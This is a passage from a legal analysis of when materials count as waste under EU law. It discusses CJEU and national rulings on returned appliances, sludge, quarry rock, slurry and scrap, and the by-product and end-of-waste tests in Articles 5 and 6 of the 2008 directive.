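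A court in Rotterdam imposed a suspended fine of €5,000 on Tronex for preparing to export waste without notifying the authorities or obtaining their consent. Tronex appealed, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice when such goods are waste. It also asked what percentage of defective appliances would make a whole consignment waste.

In *Tronex*, Advocate General Kokott (2019) first asked whether the goods were a burden that their holder would want to get rid of. She thought nobody could assume this of Tronex, which was selling them. But the sale alone did not determine whether the goods were waste, so she considered each type separately.

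Unopened leftover stock was the easiest to classify. It was not waste unless further evidence showed otherwise, because offering goods that no longer sell in one market to buyers in another makes sense economically and as a way to save resources. Appliances that nobody could repair at reasonable cost were "unquestionably" waste.

Returned appliances were harder to classify. A customer who takes a kettle back for a refund does not discard it, just as the buyer of Shell's contaminated diesel did not discard the fuel by returning it. But once the retailer has the kettle back, nobody knows whether it works. Kokott thought it must count as waste unless a prompt inspection removes the doubt. If it works, or has only a small defect and can be sold without repair, it is not waste. If it needs repair before it will work, it is waste, even if the repair would be cheap, because the retailer may not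 carry it out.

Tronex objected that some new goods are defective too. Kokott answered that people can normally assume new goods work, while a return carries the risk that the product was faulty or that the customer damaged it. She considered the duty to inspect reasonable because the retailer decides what happens to the goods next.

Oddly, this reasoning means that a returned kettle in perfect working order can be waste until somebody tests it. Testing gives the authorities a reason to believe that somebody will use the kettle, but it doesn't change the kettle itself. Treating the kettle as waste until then makes sense if the definition is meant to identify goods whose future is doubtful, but much less sense as a description of whether anybody has "discarded" it.

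Shipping appliances loose also suggested that Tronex was discarding at least some of them, because they were unlikely to survive the journey undamaged. In Kokott's view, a large consignment of returned goods was waste unless every item was properly protected against damage and somebody had first established that every item worked.

EU legislators had already adopted similar requirements in a directive on electrical waste. A shipper who claims to be sending used equipment must have an invoice, test records for every item, a declaration that nothing in the load is waste, and adequate packaging. Without these, the authorities must presume that the shipment is illegal. This presumption broadens what is treated as waste, unlike the kind that the Court had forbidden member states to create.

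The Court gave its judgment in July 2019. CMS lists packaging, defects, the need for repair and the certainty of re-use among the factors. It adds that the parties' description of the goods may count but does not decide whether they are waste. The Court agreed with Kokott about the unopened stock. UK Human Rights Blog's *Rejected consumer goods* (2019) reports that redundant goods in unopened original packaging are not waste "without indications to the contrary".

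### Sludge from a paper mill

The main difficulty in the kettle case was missing information. The Court had much more information in a case about a paper mill at Gratkorn in Austria, but the indicators conflicted.

Sappi, the mill's owner, ran a sewage plant jointly with the local water board. The plant treated waste water from papermaking together with municipal sewage, and the two operators burned the sludge to make steam for the mill. The regional authority accepted that 97% of the sludge came from papermaking and could be a by-product. But Austria's highest administrative court recognised no minimum share below which waste in a mixture can be ignored, so the authority treated all the sludge as waste. Changes to the boiler and the incinerator therefore needed authorisation.

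Sappi had a strong case on several of the usual indicators. The mill's designers had planned for the sludge from the start. A closed conveyor carried it to the incinerator around the clock, and burning it gave the company a considerable economic advantage. The Austrian court that referred the case considered the re-use immediate and certain. But the sludge was a residue of legally required sewage treatment, and such sludge can contain pathogens and heavy metals.

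In *Sappi Austria Produktion and Wasserverband « Region Gratkorn-Gratwein »* (2020), the CJEU held that the small share of municipal waste water in the mix was irrelevant. Once the plant had mixed the two kinds of waste water, nobody could separate them, and both had to undergo the treatment. The court considered it "common knowledge" that the holder of municipal waste water discards it. It concluded that the mixed waste water was waste, subject to checks by the Austrian court, and that the sludge's status as a residue supported classifying it as waste too.

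The Court relied heavily on the directive's aim. It said that only this interpretation would guarantee the objective of minimising the harm from waste, and it did not weigh the conveyor or the economic advantage against that conclusion. It also seems to have given common opinion more weight than in *ARCO Chemie*, where common opinion was just one possible piece of evidence. A critic could fairly say that the Court decided whether the sludge was waste by considering the sewage instead.

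Sappi could still win, because the CJEU left the Austrian court to decide whether the sludge had stopped being waste before it was burned. That would depend on whether a scientific analysis showed that the sludge was harmless. The benefit of replacing other fuels was relevant to this question, although it had not helped Sappi on the question of discarding.

### Does the list decide anything?

Many lawyers have doubted that these indicators amount to a usable method. Carnwath, deciding the recycled-oil case in England, wrote that searching for logical coherence in the Court's judgments was "probably doomed to failure". Epon wanted to use its wood, not get rid of it, and considering "all the circumstances" would not change that. In his view, the Court pays lip service to discarding but in practice gives priority to indicators derived from the directive's policy, which leaves the national judge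 to make a "value judgment".

The indicators have no fixed weights, so two judges can agree on every fact and on which indicators are present, yet disagree about whether the material is waste. Carnwath discussed two cases with opposite results. In Scotland, Lord Reed listed the indicators exhaustively and held that treated sewage sludge, which Scottish Power burned in place of coal, was still waste. In 2003 the Dutch Council of State held that fuel pellets made from industrial waste, including paper, cardboard, untreated wood and plastic film, were not waste.

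Comparing the facts makes these results look less arbitrary. Scottish Power could not burn the sludge under the same conditions of environmental protection as coal, and the treatment centre existed mainly because Scottish Water needed a new outlet for sludge that had previously gone into the sea. Nobody claimed that the Dutch pellets contained pollutants such as heavy metals, and power plants used them like regular fuel, without special precautions. The Dutch judges evidently thought that the absence of special precautions could help a holder show that a material was not waste, a point *ARCO Chemie* had left unclear.

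The same Dutch court had reached the opposite conclusion about a dirtier fuel. In December 2001 the Council of State (Raad van State, 2001) considered bales of paper and plastic that two companies had separated from unsorted household and commercial waste, bound for a German cement works. About a fifth of the material was something other than paper or plastic, and tests had found cadmium, arsenic and mercury. The companies argued that they made the bales to sell, and expected the buyer to start paying for them soon.

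The judges presumed that the companies had processed the material only to get rid of it, because the bales were a residue with no known use except burning, which is a common way to recover waste. They found nothing in the companies' arguments or documents to justify a different conclusion.

The best reply to the objection, as this decision illustrates, is that the list narrows what the parties can usefully argue. A company cannot win merely by showing that its fuel burns cleanly or that somebody might pay for it. It has to produce evidence about where the material came from, what it contains and how certain its use is. The list also shows that the holder is likely to lose if that evidence is missing. *ARCO Chemie* left questions of proof to national law, but the Raad van State expected the companies to rebut its presumption, and Kokott expected the retailer to test the kettles. Afval Circulair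 likewise tells Dutch officials that the burden of proof rests on the holder.

The reply works better for the kettles than for the sludge. A rule about the burden of proof can settle a case when nobody has tested the goods, but it helps much less when both sides know the facts and disagree about which ones matter most. Lazíková and Rumanovská (2024), in *Waste in the EU Law*, still consider the concept "very vague" because the meaning of "discard" depends on the circumstances of each case. According to the Dutch guidance, written more than twenty years after *ARCO Chemie*, disagreements over the word still delay decisions and lead to long lawsuits.

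This uncertainty is especially serious in criminal cases, because people must be able to find out in advance what the law will punish. Kokott thought that any informed lawyer would recognise an irreparable appliance as waste, and that earlier judgments had settled many other situations or dealt with similar enough ones. But she did not think it had been obvious that a returned appliance was waste merely because nobody had tested or repaired it. She proposed that courts punish exporters on that basis only for shipments made after the electrical waste rules had fully taken effect in national law or, at the latest, after the Court's judgment. The inspection at Tronex took place four days before the Dutch version of those rules came into force.

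## By-products: residues that are not waste

Olive residues, copper offcuts and ARCO's LUWA-bottoms are all production residues, and the Court of Justice treats that origin as evidence that they have been discarded. But a sawmill that sends all its sawdust to a chipboard factory under a standing contract doesn't seem to be getting rid of a burden, and under European law the sawdust can be a by-product instead of waste.

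When the Court first accepted this idea, in 2002, it wrote that a leftover might count "not as a residue but as a by-product", as if a material had to be one or the other. Later usage made by-products a kind of residue. The European Commission's *Interpretative Communication on waste and by-products* (2007) defined a production residue as material that nobody deliberately produced, which may or may not be waste, and a by-product as a residue that is not waste. Similarly, under the 2008 directive, a material that was not the primary aim of production can be a by-product only if it meets four conditions. The producer therefore has to bring the leftover within an exception, whereas under the earlier wording a judge chose between two descriptions of it.

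### Two heaps of Finnish rock

In November 1994, Palin Granit applied for a licence to run a granite quarry in south-west Finland. Between 65% and 80% of the stone would be left over, about 50,000 cubic metres a year, and the company planned to store it on a neighbouring site until somebody wanted it. A municipal board granted the licence, but Finnish law did not let municipalities license landfills, so the board was the wrong authority to approve the quarry if the leftover stone was waste.

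The company argued that the stone had the same mineral composition as the bedrock, was harmless, and could be used in embankments, harbours and breakwaters as it was. In *Palin Granit Oy and Vehmassalon kansanterveystyön kuntayhtymän hallitus* (2002), the European Court of Justice held that the stone was waste. The court saw no reason to apply waste law to materials that have economic value as products without processing. But because it had to interpret "waste" widely, it restricted by-products with the test that Italy's exemption later failed. Re-use must be "not a mere possibility but a certainty", without prior processing and as an integral part of the production process.

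The granite did not qualify as a by-product because its re-use was not certain. It might one day be used in harbours and embankments, but until then the company would have to store it, perhaps for years. The Court regarded such storage as a burden on the holder and a possible source of the pollution that the directive was meant to reduce. Since the company could not expect to re-use all the stone, all of it was waste, including any it eventually sold.

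The stone could be waste even though it was harmless. EU law had a separate directive on hazardous waste, so the general concept of waste could not depend on hazard. The Court also said that a thing's harmlessness does not settle what its owner intends to do with it.

The same Finnish court soon asked about a chromium mine in Lapland. Each year the mine produced about 1.1 million tonnes of ore and 8 million tonnes of other rock, and some 100 million tonnes of rock already lay in heaps. Processing the ore left sand, which the company kept in settling ponds. The company expected to use some of the rock to fill the mine, but only after 70 to 100 years. Perhaps a fifth of the rock could become gravel, and some of the heaps might stay there permanently.

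In *AvestaPolarit Chrome* (2003), the European Court of Justice divided this material by its use. An operator who uses unprocessed rock or sand to fill galleries that the mine has to fill needs it for his main activity, so he is not discarding it. The use must be lawful, and he must be able to identify the material physically and give the authority sufficient guarantees that he will use it that way. The authority decides whether the storage would last too long for any real guarantee, which seems a serious obstacle for a plan that starts in 70 years.

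Everything else was waste. That included rock that would probably become gravel, because turning it into gravel was a recovery operation and the mine itself had no use for it. Landscaping the heaps did not count as a use either, because the Court considered it an environmentally sound way of treating waste, not a stage of mining.

edie's *Further consideration of the definition of waste*, a summary in the trade press, gives prominence to the guarantees. They matter, but the fact that separated the filling from the quarry stone was that the mine needed it. Both companies could name future uses for their rock, and a guaranteed sale of gravel would not have saved the Lapland rock. A quarry can go on cutting granite whether or not anyone builds a breakwater, while a mine with galleries to fill has to fill them with something.

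In *Court ruling has mining firms digging deep*, Carstens (2003) reported the industry's reaction. Antti Pihko, who ran AvestaPolarit's chrome division, called the ruling "totally haywire". If his mine sold its barren rock as aggregate, the rock would be waste, while the same aggregate would be a product if a competitor mined it on purpose. He could not see how rock could turn into waste after six months or even six years.

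This can be answered for most of the heap. The competitor stops digging when orders stop. The mine digs for chromium, so it brings up its 8 million tonnes however little gravel anybody wants, and it is far more likely to end up with rock that nobody will take. But this difference does not justify calling the rock waste when a buyer has already ordered it, and Pihko had the better argument about that part of the heap. The Court relied there on the need for processing, but a quarry that sells aggregate presumably crushes its rock too.

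### From the refinery to the neighbour's field

The next case, *Saetti and Frediani* (2004), concerned petroleum coke, a carbon-based fuel from refining crude oil. The director and a former director of a refinery at Gela, in Sicily, were on trial for breaches of Italian waste law. According to the summary of the Court's order on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the refinery produced the coke intentionally, and cement works, steelworks and power plants widely used such coke as fuel. The Court held that coke is not waste if it is certain to meet the energy needs of the refinery and other industries, even when it is produced while making other fuels.

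The European Commission found two lines of reasoning in the order. If the refinery made a "technical choice" to produce coke, then the coke is a product, not a residue. But even if refining yielded coke automatically, it would still be a product as long as all of it was certain to be used, mainly for the same purposes as the refinery's other fuels. On either line, the refinery could sell the coke to another company, whereas the rock in Lapland had escaped waste law only because the mine would use it itself.

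The Commission took Spain to court over some 200 pig farms around the lower Ter in Catalonia, where nitrate in the groundwater averaged 61 milligrams per litre against a limit of 50 for drinking water. It argued that pig slurry could be a by-product only if it was used on the farm that produced it, and that these farms produced far more than they could use.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that slurry can fall outside waste law if farmers lawfully spread it as fertiliser on clearly identified parcels of land and store it only as long as the spreading requires. The land need not belong to the farm that produced the slurry. The Catalan farmers in the case were spreading theirs under regional rules on good practice, so they were not seeking to discard it. The carcasses of pigs that had died on the farms were waste, however,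 because EU law obliged the farmers to get rid of them.

The Court regarded any groundwater pollution from the spreading as a matter for a separate directive on nitrates from farming, and did not consider it when deciding whether the slurry was waste.

In Donal Brady's case, the Court had to say what "certain" meant. Brady kept about 2,000 sows in County Longford, Ireland, and his farm produced 30,000 cubic metres of effluent a year, according to a summary on InforMEA of the earlier Irish judgment. When he applied to expand in 1998, he said that his tanks could hold a year's slurry and that other farmers had agreed to buy it. The Irish Environmental Protection Agency gave him a licence but made him responsible for how the buyers used the slurry. By his account, he had to keep a register of the weather during each spreading, the forecast for the next 24 hours and the nutrient needs of every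 plot, on land he did not control.

The Irish High Court dismissed Donal Brady's challenge, and the Supreme Court referred the case to the European Court of Justice. In *Donal Brady v Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the European court first held, against Brady, that effluent from an intensive pig farm is in principle waste, because the farmer did not set out to produce it and anyone who spreads it must take special precautions.

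The Court accepted that slurry can still be a by-product even though nobody can be absolutely certain that a buyer will use it until he has spread it. The producer needs firm commitments from buyers to take the slurry for identified plots. His tanks must not leak, and he may store only what he needs to fulfil existing contracts for the current spreading season and the next. The arrangement must also give him some advantage beyond getting rid of the slurry, which a judge can assess from the price and other terms of sale. The Court thus largely replaced a prediction about future use with a list of present arrangements that an inspector can check.

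The slurry could still become waste later if a buyer dumped it, and the buyer would then be its holder. Even if the slurry was waste from the start, the agency's solution failed, because Brady could lawfully hand it only to buyers with a permit or an exemption, and those buyers would be responsible for their own compliance.

Between 2002 and 2013, the Court gave up any requirement that the producer use the material himself. It kept the requirement of use in the same process mainly in its wording. In *Palin Granit*, re-use had to be an integral part of the production process. In the slurry cases, it had to be part of "the continuing process of production", a phrase that covers spreading pig slurry on someone else's barley only if it is read very loosely.

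### The four conditions of Article 5

The European Commission had advised against putting a definition of by-products into the directive. It feared that the Court's phrases, taken out of context, might create new uncertainties, and it preferred guidelines that it could adapt to new technologies. The legislators wrote a definition anyway, in Article 5 of the 2008 directive. Under the text that the Court applied in *Porr Bau*, a leftover from a production process can be a by-product only if it meets all of these conditions:

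1. Its further use is certain.

2. Somebody can use it directly, without further processing "other than normal industrial practice".

3. It is produced as an integral part of a production process.

4. Its further use is lawful. It must meet all relevant product, environmental and health requirements for that use, and the use must not lead to overall adverse impacts on the environment or human health.

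The third condition settles the difficulty about the pigs and the barley. It requires the production of the material to be integral, where previously its re-use had to be. Slurry easily meets this condition because raising pigs always produces it, and it does not matter whose field it ends up on.

Several of the other words still require judgment. "Certain" has the meaning the Court gave it in *Brady*, but how firm a commitment must be, and how far ahead it must reach, will vary with the trade. Whether use is certain also depends on location. The Commission observed in 2007 that lignite fly ash will often be waste because power stations regularly send it to landfill, but that a local outlet might make its use certain. The same ash could therefore be waste at one power station and not at another.

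"Normal industrial practice" is harder to define. The Court's original test allowed no further processing at all, yet few materials go straight from one factory into another's machines. They may first be washed, dried, refined or mixed with something else, at either factory or somewhere in between. Before Article 5 existed, the Commission accepted that ironworks could crush blast-furnace slag to the right size, because it saw crushing as part of making iron. But crushing rock into gravel had kept the Lapland rock within waste law. EUFJE (2005), a forum of European judges who hear environmental cases, recorded a Finnish ruling that nickel slag was not waste although it was dried and sifted. The phrase "normal industrial practice" allows for such results, but an official still has to decide which treatments are normal, and in which industry.

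Deciding whether a use has "overall adverse impacts" requires a weighing, but the directive does not specify what to compare. Farmers want slurry because it adds nitrogen to their fields, but that nitrogen can also pollute wells. Manufactured fertiliser has the same two effects. The Commission had suggested comparing a by-product, where possible, with the material it replaces. On that approach, spreading slurry might be found to have no overall adverse impact because the alternative is equally bad, even if the slurry pollutes a well.

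### Soil for Austrian farmers

Several farmers asked the Austrian building firm Porr Bau for soil to level and improve their fields. The firm did not know at first whether it could help, but it later chose a suitable construction project and supplied them with soil excavated there. The soil was uncontaminated and belonged to class A1, the highest quality class in Austrian law. In May 2018 the firm asked the district authority to declare that the soil was not waste. More than two years later the authority decided that the soil was waste and had not ceased to be waste, mainly because the firm had not complied with formal criteria in the federal waste plan.

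The Austrian government argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that a builder's main aim is usually to get on with the project unhindered, so he removes soil from the site to get rid of it. That is a sensible description of most building sites, but it fits Porr Bau less well because the firm had chosen the site with the farmers in mind. On the reported facts, the Court doubted that the firm had meant to discard the soil. It then went through the conditions in Article 5 for the regional court in Styria.

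**Certain use.** The regional court had to check that the farmers had made a binding commitment to take the soil for identified works, that the firm had delivered only the quantity those works needed, and that the soil had gone into them. The firm could store the soil for a reasonable time, but no longer than its contracts required.

**No further processing.** A quality control had shown that the soil was clean, but the regional court still had to check that the soil had not needed treatment before use. Testing did not count against the firm here, which makes sense because buyers also test ordinary products.

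**An integral part of production.** It is not obvious that a builder runs a "production process", as this condition requires. The Court, following its Advocate General, reasoned that construction is an economic activity that transforms land, and that excavation is usually one of its first steps. On this reading the condition excludes very little, because almost any leftover arises at some usual step of some economic activity.

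**Lawful use without overall harm.** The soil passed its analysis before the farmers used it, and the federal plan reportedly authorised soil of this class for improving land. The Court added that such use saves natural resources and fits the directive's order of priorities, which puts preventing waste first. It also cited the directive's recovery target for construction waste, but this is weaker support because the target expressly excludes naturally occurring soil and stones.

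The Court concluded that national law may not classify top-quality soil as waste if its holder neither intends nor is required to discard it and it meets the conditions of Article 5. Requiring both is puzzling, because soil that its holder is not discarding already falls outside the definition of waste, whether or not it meets those conditions. Yet under Article 5 a leftover can be a by-product "only if" it meets the conditions, which suggests that a leftover that fails one of them is waste whatever its holder intends. The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because the soil seemed likely to satisfy both requirements. The choice could decide many disputes, since a holder may sincerely plan to use a material but not yet have a contract to prove it.

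If the regional court found that the soil had been waste after all, it would then have to ask whether the soil had since become a product again, under a separate article with its own conditions. Austrian law made this depend partly on formal criteria for record-keeping and documentation, which the regional court said had no bearing on environmental protection. The Court accepted that paperwork may be necessary to ensure that a material is safe and of good quality. But a state may not keep classifying clean soil as waste because of formalities that are irrelevant to the environment, if they undermine the directive's aims. The Court also rejected the Austrian rule that soil stops being waste only once it has been used in place of raw materials, because checking the soil can itself be a recovery operation.

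This part of the ruling does not excuse a producer from proving that he has a by-product. The farmers' binding commitment is also paperwork, but it bears directly on whether the soil will be used in a field or dumped in a ditch.

### Does the exception let producers escape?

One objection to the exception is that the producer benefits from it and also holds most of the evidence. The European Commission warned that someone might offer a token price for a material just to keep it out of the waste regime and away from proper treatment plants. If the authorities wrongly accept that a material is a by-product, they may not find out until it causes pollution.

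The European Court of Justice answered part of this objection in *Brady*, where it held that national law may place the burden of proof on the producer, provided that it does not make by-product status excessively difficult to prove. A token price is unlikely to show that the producer gains any advantage beyond getting rid of the material. A by-product becomes waste if someone later dumps it, though an inspector may then have trouble tracing where it came from.

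Defenders of the exception reply that without it, useful materials would be labelled as waste, which would put buyers off. The regional court in Styria feared that builders would dispose of good soil while others dug up raw materials. The Commission shared the concern but reported that the effect depends on the industry. In some sectors, companies trade materials freely across the EU even though the law classes them as waste, while in food and drink a leftover may be hard to sell unless it is clearly a product. The waste label also does not forbid re-use. In *Palin Granit*, the European Court of Justice pointed out that member states could exempt some recovery operations from permits. The claim that useful material would be thrown away without the exception is therefore strong for animal feed made from brewery leftovers, but weaker for quarry stone.

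The exception's defenders seem to have the better case on the risk of dumping. Tromans was not worried about a producer with a binding contract, a named field and a reason to want the sale. The exception is much less convincing where the harm comes from the intended use. A contract shows that slurry will reach a field, but not that the field can absorb it. This gap in protection was especially wide in Ireland when Brady got his licence, because the state had not yet put the nitrates directive into national law. The Court observed that if waste law did not apply to the slurry, no other legislation would, yet its conditions for a by-product did not require that another law cover it.

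The fourth condition of Article 5 now deals with this risk, and an English case shows that it can defeat a producer's claim that a residue is a by-product. The council in Herefordshire had adopted a minerals and waste plan that treated livestock manure as waste. According to Ashfords' *How is 'waste' defined on farms?* (2025), the policy required anyone proposing new livestock units to explain how they would manage the slurry and to demonstrate at least "nutrient neutrality". The National Farmers' Union challenged the plan in the High Court. It argued, according to FTB Chambers' *Poultry and Pollution*, that chicken manure is a by-product because farmers typically use it as fertiliser rather than discard it.

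The court dismissed the challenge on 10 March 2025. Gateley's *One chicken's manure is another man's trash according to High Court* explains that the judge relied on the condition about adverse impacts, because phosphate from the manure was demonstrably harming the river. The union also invoked a separate exclusion for manure used in farming without harm to the environment, and wanted the court to assume that other pollution rules would prevent any harm. According to River Action's *NFU v Herefordshire Council* (2025), a campaign group's account, the judge refused to assume this when the rules were clearly failing.

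This protects the river better than the reasoning in the Spanish case did, but it makes a farmer's position harder to predict. He can arrange a buyer's contract and a named field himself, but whether more phosphate does overall harm depends on the state of the river, and so partly on how much manure his neighbours have already spread.

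## When waste stops being waste

By-products are never waste in law, but most recycled material was thrown away before someone made it useful again. The steel in a new washing machine may come partly from scrapped cars, yet the buyer doesn't need a waste permit because the steel stopped being waste at some point before the machine was sold.

The European definition of waste gives little help in deciding when waste stops being waste. It defines waste by the act of discarding, which explains how a car becomes waste, but a steelworks has no opposite act by which to un-discard it. Until 2008 the directives contained no separate test for when waste status ends, so courts had to derive one from the word "discard". If waste status ends too early, a dealer can remove dirty material from waste controls after only a quick sort. If it ends too late, a factory using recovered material needs permits that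 a competitor using virgin material doesn't, even when the two materials are equally clean.

### Powdered wood

The CJEU faced this problem in *ARCO Chemie* with Epon's demolition wood. The wood had clearly started out as waste. The Dutch judges asked, in substance, whether it had stopped being waste once it was turned into chips and powder, before it was burned.

The local associations thought chipped wood was still waste, since chipping leaves the toxic substances in it. Epon argued that recycled wood was no longer waste if burning it was no more hazardous than burning a primary raw material. The Commission and the governments that took part regarded sorting and chipping as mere pre-treatment. In their view, waste status ends only with a complete recovery operation, when industry can process the material like a raw material or a furnace has used its energy.

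The Court adopted neither Epon's test nor the governments'. Its reasoning, in paragraphs 94 to 97 of the judgment, runs as follows:

1. A complete recovery operation may give a material all the properties of a raw material. The material can still be waste if its holder discards it, or intends or is required to.

2. A complete recovery operation is therefore only one factor, and does not settle the matter.

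3. This applies all the more to sorting and pre-treatment. Grinding impregnated wood to powder does not remove the toxic substances, so the powder is not like a raw material that people can use "in the same conditions of environmental protection".

4. The national court must consider all the circumstances and compare them with the definition, bearing in mind the directive's aim.

The first two steps are valid, but they show only that the powder could become waste again if Epon discarded it, not that it had remained waste since it was first discarded. A builder can also discard new timber, and nobody concludes from this that the timber may be waste while he is still building with it.

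Judges in Britain struggled with the passage, which one called "Delphic". Lord Reed, in Scotland, took the Court to mean only that a holder might fail to find a market for recovered material and have to get rid of it. Carnwath wrote in *R(OSS Group Limited) v Environment Agency* that after many readings the passage "remains a mystery to me". He accepted Lord Reed's explanation as possible but doubted that the Court would have mentioned something so remote, since Epon meant to burn the wood itself and needed no market.

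The third step is more useful. Carnwath inferred from it that at least two objective factors matter: whether the recovered material has the same characteristics as a raw material, and whether people can use it under the same conditions of environmental protection. He found this hard to reconcile with the Court's statement, in the same judgment, that clean burning is irrelevant to whether somebody has discarded a fuel. One possible reconciliation is that safety cannot prevent a thing from becoming waste but can help show that it has stopped being waste. The Court did not draw that distinction, and under its fourth step the national judge must apply the test of "discard" to both questions.

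### Scrap on its way to the furnace

Mayer Parry, an English scrap-metal company, collected metal from industrial sources, including used packaging. It inspected, sorted, cleaned and shredded the metal to make grade 3B material, which still contained impurities such as paint, oil and non-metallic particles. Steelmakers bought the material and melted it, which removed the impurities.

The company litigated against the Environment Agency twice. Carnwath decided the first case in 1999. In 2007 he still considered his summary of "discard" in that judgment fair, although he accepted that later case law had overtaken much of the rest. In the second case, the English court asked the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether grade 3B material was still waste, and whether producing it counted as recycling under the EU's separate directive on packaging.

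In 2003 the Court of Justice dealt first with the packaging directive. It held that recycling is complete only when it has produced a new material or product with characteristics comparable to the original's. Shredded metal with paint on it did not qualify, but the ingots, sheets and coils that steelmakers made from it did. The Court gave no separate answer under the general waste directive because it thought the answer would be the same.

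A year later, in *Niselli*, the Court applied similar reasoning to the general directive. Mr Niselli, an Italian, had been transporting iron and steel from dismantled machines and vehicles for use in the steel industry without a waste licence. Carnwath was surprised that the case reached the Court, since he saw no serious basis for denying that the load was waste. The Court held that such materials remain waste "until they have actually been recycled into steel products". It also held that they stop being waste at that point, because the recycled steel is then hard to distinguish from steel made with primary raw materials.

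This answer is clear enough for an inspector who stops a lorry full of scrap to apply on the spot, but it is strict. Every firm between the scrapyard and the steelworks is handling waste, and so is the steelworks, however clean the scrap is and however much it paid for it. The Court had also changed the comparison. It had asked whether the recovered powdered wood resembled a raw material, but for scrap it asked whether the finished steel resembled the material that had become scrap. Metal could therefore replace ore in a furnace and still be waste.

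### Waste oil as fuel

OSS Group collected used lubricating and fuel oil from garages and workshops and converted it into fuel for sale. The company thought the oil stopped being waste when processing was complete, but the Environment Agency thought it remained waste until somebody burned it.

The dispute became urgent in December 2005, when the EU's directive on waste incineration began to apply to existing plants. If OSS's oil was waste, a power station that burned it would have to meet the standards for waste incinerators, which were more expensive to meet than those for burning virgin fuel oil. OSS had expected this and had invested in a better process, whose product it called "clean fuel oil". The parties disagreed about how clean it was, but the courts did not decide that question. The Court of Appeal had to decide only whether lubricating oil, which had never been a fuel, could become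 waste and later be burnt as something other than waste.

In a companion case, Solvent Resource Management distilled waste solvents into products for sale. Everyone agreed that the distillates were no longer waste when the company sold them, but the Agency maintained that they were waste if the company burned them in its own plants. Burton, the High Court judge, agreed with the Agency. He read *ARCO Chemie* to mean that a material that has become "ex-waste" can become waste again, because burning it for energy is a further recovery operation and therefore a further act of discarding. Carnwath rejected this reasoning because the Court of Justice had expressly refused to equate a listed recovery operation with discarding.

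The company, the Agency and the environment ministry, Defra, each proposed a test.

| Party | When the waste oil stops being waste |
|---|---|
| OSS | When somebody has made it to a specification, its use is certain, and it can replace a virgin fuel without further processing, under the same conditions of environmental protection and without greater harm |
| Environment Agency | When it burns, whatever treatment it has had, unless it was fuel oil to begin with and treatment has made it chemically and physically identical to the original |
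| Defra | When it has the same characteristics as a virgin material that people normally burn, so that the two can hardly be distinguished |

On appeal, OSS's barristers, including Stephen Tromans, reduced the company's test to whether the material was similar enough to the virgin product to be a genuine replacement and whether using it carried similar environmental risks.

Carnwath rejected the Agency's test because, under it, the Court of Justice could have decided *ARCO Chemie* simply by finding that both Dutch fuels were going to be burned and were therefore waste. Instead, the Court held that burning a material for energy does not prove that anybody has discarded it. The Agency also warned that officials would find it hard to choose the virgin material for comparison. Carnwath thought the choice would be reasonably clear in most cases, and that any remaining difficulty came from the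 imprecise definition.

The Agency also relied on a separate directive on waste oils, which prioritized refining them back into base oils over burning them. It argued that waste oil remained waste unless it was refined in this way. Carnwath saw no sign that the directive was meant to change the general definition of waste.

Carnwath agreed with Defra that the answer to the legal question was yes, but found its test too narrow. Defra had taken the words "hardly be distinguished" from *Niselli*, where they compared steel made from scrap with other finished steel, not a recovered material with the raw material it replaces. Carnwath saw no reason to require such a close resemblance. "The objectives of the Directive do not include mimicry," he wrote. He thought it should be enough that the waste has been turned into a distinct, marketable product, as long as people can use it just as they would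 an ordinary fuel and it does the environment no more harm.

### Sludge pellets and fuel pellets

Carnwath tested this view against the Scottish and Dutch decisions about pellets. He praised both, although Lord Reed had found that Scottish Power's sludge pellets were waste and the Dutch Council of State had found that Icopower's fuel pellets were not.

Icopower started with industrial waste, which could include textiles, canteen leftovers, glass, stone and cans as well as paper and plastic. It shredded the mixture, removed the metals and separated the parts that burned well from those that didn't. It then adjusted the moisture of the remaining "fluff" and pressed it into pellets for power and heating plants. The Dutch judges noted that the company made the pellets solely as fuel, and considered them equivalent to regular fuels.

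Carnwath's approach can distinguish the cases by how cleanly each fuel could replace an ordinary one, but Lord Reed had a further reason. He thought that drying sludge and pressing it into pellets did not reclaim any distinct substance from it, and that burning the pellets recovered only energy. That reason is closer to the Agency's test than Carnwath acknowledged. Icopower's customers also recovered energy by burning, so the difference has to lie in the sorting, which gave Icopower a product quite unlike the mixture it had collected. A company that started with cleaner waste would need less sorting and might find it harder to show that it had made anything new.

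Carnwath's approach has the advantage that it depends on what the material will do, and doesn't attribute to its buyer a wish to get rid of it. However, the material only has to be as clean as what it replaces. A recovered oil, for example, passes if it is no dirtier than heavy oil, and ordinary pollution law then has to control both.

### Why the judgment gave no test

Carnwath thought the case-law lacked coherence because the Court of Justice kept applying the definition where it had no practical relevance. The intention to discard may be a useful guide while a material is with its original producer, but not once somebody has bought it to use. Carnwath accepted that such a sale should not end waste status, but because of the directive's aims rather than any supposed wish of the buyer to discard it. Those aims require the controls to continue until somebody has recovered or disposed of the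 material acceptably.

The Court of Justice had repeatedly declined to develop criteria for deciding when waste stops being waste, so national judges had to make a value judgment. Carnwath assumed that the Court had declined deliberately, because five governments, the Commission and an Advocate General had all assisted it in *ARCO Chemie*. He saw little point in asking it again.

Carnwath also declined to set a definitive test himself. He thought an English court should not supply one when the European Court of Justice had declined to, and the facts about OSS's oil were still in dispute. OSS won its appeal without a ruling on whether its oil was waste. Carnwath urged Defra and the Agency to agree on practical guidance, since part of the problem was that they had come to court with different tests.

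### Article 6

The 2008 directive supplied the missing test. Under Article 6, as amended in 2018, material that has undergone recycling or another recovery operation ceases to be waste if it meets four conditions:

1. Its users will put it to specific purposes.

2. There is a market or demand for it.

3. It meets the technical requirements for those purposes, and the legislation and standards that apply to products.

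4. Its use will not lead to overall adverse impacts on the environment or human health.

None of these conditions depends on whether anybody is discarding the material, so an official can apply them to a buyer like Epon without inventing an intention to discard. They are also easier to meet in one respect than the conditions for by-products, because they require only a market for the material, not certainty of further use. In *Mayer Parry*, Advocate General Alber suggested a possible justification for this when he remarked that people would very rarely want to discard material they had recycled at considerable expense. That reasoning is less persuasive where the recovery operation is cheap, and in *Porr Bau* the Court accepted that merely checking soil could qualify as a recovery operation.

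The EU can turn the conditions into detailed criteria for particular materials, as it did for iron, steel and aluminium scrap in 2011, crushed glass in 2012 and copper scrap in 2013.

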